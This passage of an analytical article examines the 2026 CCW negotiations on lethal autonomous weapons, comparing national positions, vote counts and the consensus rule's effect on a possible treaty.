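The legal scholar Aurel Sari, writing on EJIL: Talk!, calls the paragraph a mixed success. Earlier drafts had required the components to be "functionally integrated", which excluded equipment that helps a weapon without being needed for it, such as a military weather station. The new phrase, "operating together", is looser. In a network of sensors, computers and launchers, it may be impossible to decide in advance which parts belong to the autonomous weapon, and a state might have to review equipment that is not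 itself a weapon. That equipment could include targeting software like Maven if it fed targets directly to an autonomous weapon.

### Why governments want different things

The ICRC and many governments support banning some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest. In August the ICRC proposed a ban on systems triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of people, or whose target profile represents people. The wording closely follows the landmine treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine. The ICRC struggles to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not seriously endanger civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also fears that armed groups and criminals would acquire them. Austria adds that without common rules, each country will interpret the law differently.

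An army short of soldiers may want drones that search for enemy infantry, but the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would forbid them even in a trench where no civilian has been for a year. The ICRC would answer that a soldier might surrender in that trench. Commanders would probably accept limits on where and for how long these drones operate more easily than a complete ban, but such limits do not solve the problem of surrender.

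Russia's delegate told the September meeting that humanitarian law fully applies to weapons using AI, and that he saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions. He also expected autonomous weapons to reduce the harm war causes. Russia accepts that human control is important but wants each state to decide what form it should take.

Russia is right that an indiscriminate attack is illegal whatever weapon an army uses. Existing law already protected the civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, even if a Russian drone did choose the target by itself. A new treaty would add to that law if it prohibited the weapon before anyone launched it, or set limits that outsiders could check. Under the Russian approach, each government can choose its own form of control, and its rivals have no agreed standard for judging that control.

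The United States also relies heavily on existing law, but wants to explain in more detail how it applies. *Human Responsibility Retained*, a report from the Lieber Institute, a research centre at West Point, sets out the American reasoning that an attacker's legal duties already require human judgement and that fixed rules may not suit every weapon and mission. In September, American diplomats praised the report and asked for a mandate of several years, with expert subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. These exchanges could produce useful guidance, especially on testing, where armies have experience that diplomats lack, but each government would be free to ignore it.

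China says it supports developing new rules within the CCW, under a mandate that every member can accept. In a 2022 working paper it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described by five characteristics: they are lethal, operate without human intervention from start to finish, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five to be banned, adding an off switch would exempt it, so China can support a ban in principle while developing nearly any weapon its army is likely to want.

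India worries that a treaty would stigmatise useful technology and ignore the different threats that countries face, and it wants further discussion in the CCW. Türkiye opposes using the Group's work as a step towards a treaty, and opposes any rule requiring companies to share source code or training data. That position is understandable in a country with a large drone industry, but it obstructs verification, because inspectors cannot check a target profile they are not allowed to see.

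### A majority without a treaty

Support for negotiations kept growing while the text got weaker. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 supporting states in August, including 66 CCW members. By the end of the September session, Human Rights Watch reported 76, including 70 members. Those 70 members are about 55 per cent of the CCW's 128, and a two-thirds majority would need 86.

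The UN General Assembly can pass resolutions without consensus, and has produced larger majorities. In November 2025 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, supported a resolution on autonomous weapons by 156 votes to 5, with the United States and Russia against. The resolution reaffirmed that no one may use a weapon that cannot comply with humanitarian law, and welcomed the Group's work in Geneva. Countries could vote for it without committing themselves to a ban, so the total overstates support for a strict treaty.

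The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Review conferences are held about every five years to decide the CCW's future work. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays The Guardian's reporting, says that an overwhelming majority wanted a mandate leading to a binding treaty. The talks ran all night and broke down over Russian objections shortly before 5 a.m. on 21 November.

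Members instead agreed on a two-year mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may have no legal force, with further meetings in 2027. This mandate goes further than the previous one, which covered only the elements of an instrument. But the same governments must still reach consensus, and Austria had warned in September that another round of discussion would not resolve their disagreements. Panama had suggested cutting the meetings to five days a year if they were only going to repeat old debates.

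### Consensus or a treaty made elsewhere

When decisions require consensus, a clause can be dropped even though almost every government likes it. If each of 128 governments had a 99 per cent chance of accepting a clause, and they decided independently, the chance that none would object would be 0.99¹²⁸, or about 28 per cent. Real governments bargain and follow their allies, so this figure is only an illustration.

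In principle, the supporters of a strong text have the same veto. Switzerland or Brazil could have refused to adopt the report when others went beyond the limits the two countries had described on 3 September. They accepted it because they did not want to enter the Review Conference with nothing agreed. A government that thinks existing law is sufficient loses little if talks fail, so it can hold out for longer. The consensus rule therefore gave Russia and the United States more influence than one vote each would suggest.

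A serious argument for keeping the talks in the CCW is that a treaty binding Austria, Panama and New Zealand but none of the main developers of autonomous weapons would restrict few of the weapons now in development. South Africa, which supports a negotiating mandate, cautioned against moving to another forum because the CCW includes countries with very different security interests and military technology. South Korea wants all the major states involved. If there were several competing sets of rules, governments could also choose whichever one suited them.

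A CCW protocol would bind only the states that joined it, so Russia could let others negotiate one and stay out. By blocking the negotiations, it prevents them from creating a standard that critics could use against it, as campaigners used the landmine treaty against countries that never joined. Outsiders would have little reason to block a treaty that had no effect on them.

States could also pursue a new protocol inside the CCW. Panama suggested exploring Article 8, which allows a majority of the members to call for a conference on a new protocol. Seventy members are already a majority. The conference would have to adopt the protocol by consensus, as states did with the original convention, but using Article 8 could at least produce a full draft before anyone had a chance to veto it.

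Governments negotiating a treaty outside the CCW could decide by a two-thirds vote, as they did on landmines, and restore the clauses they lost in September. They could require weapons to be predictable, ban those that target people, and set stricter limits in towns than at sea. Their own armies would have to comply, and arms companies that wanted to sell to them would have a reason to meet the standard. But Poland and the Baltic states, which have just left the landmine treaty, are unlikely to give up a weapon that Russia keeps, so negotiators would have to choose between writing rules those countries could accept and going ahead without them.
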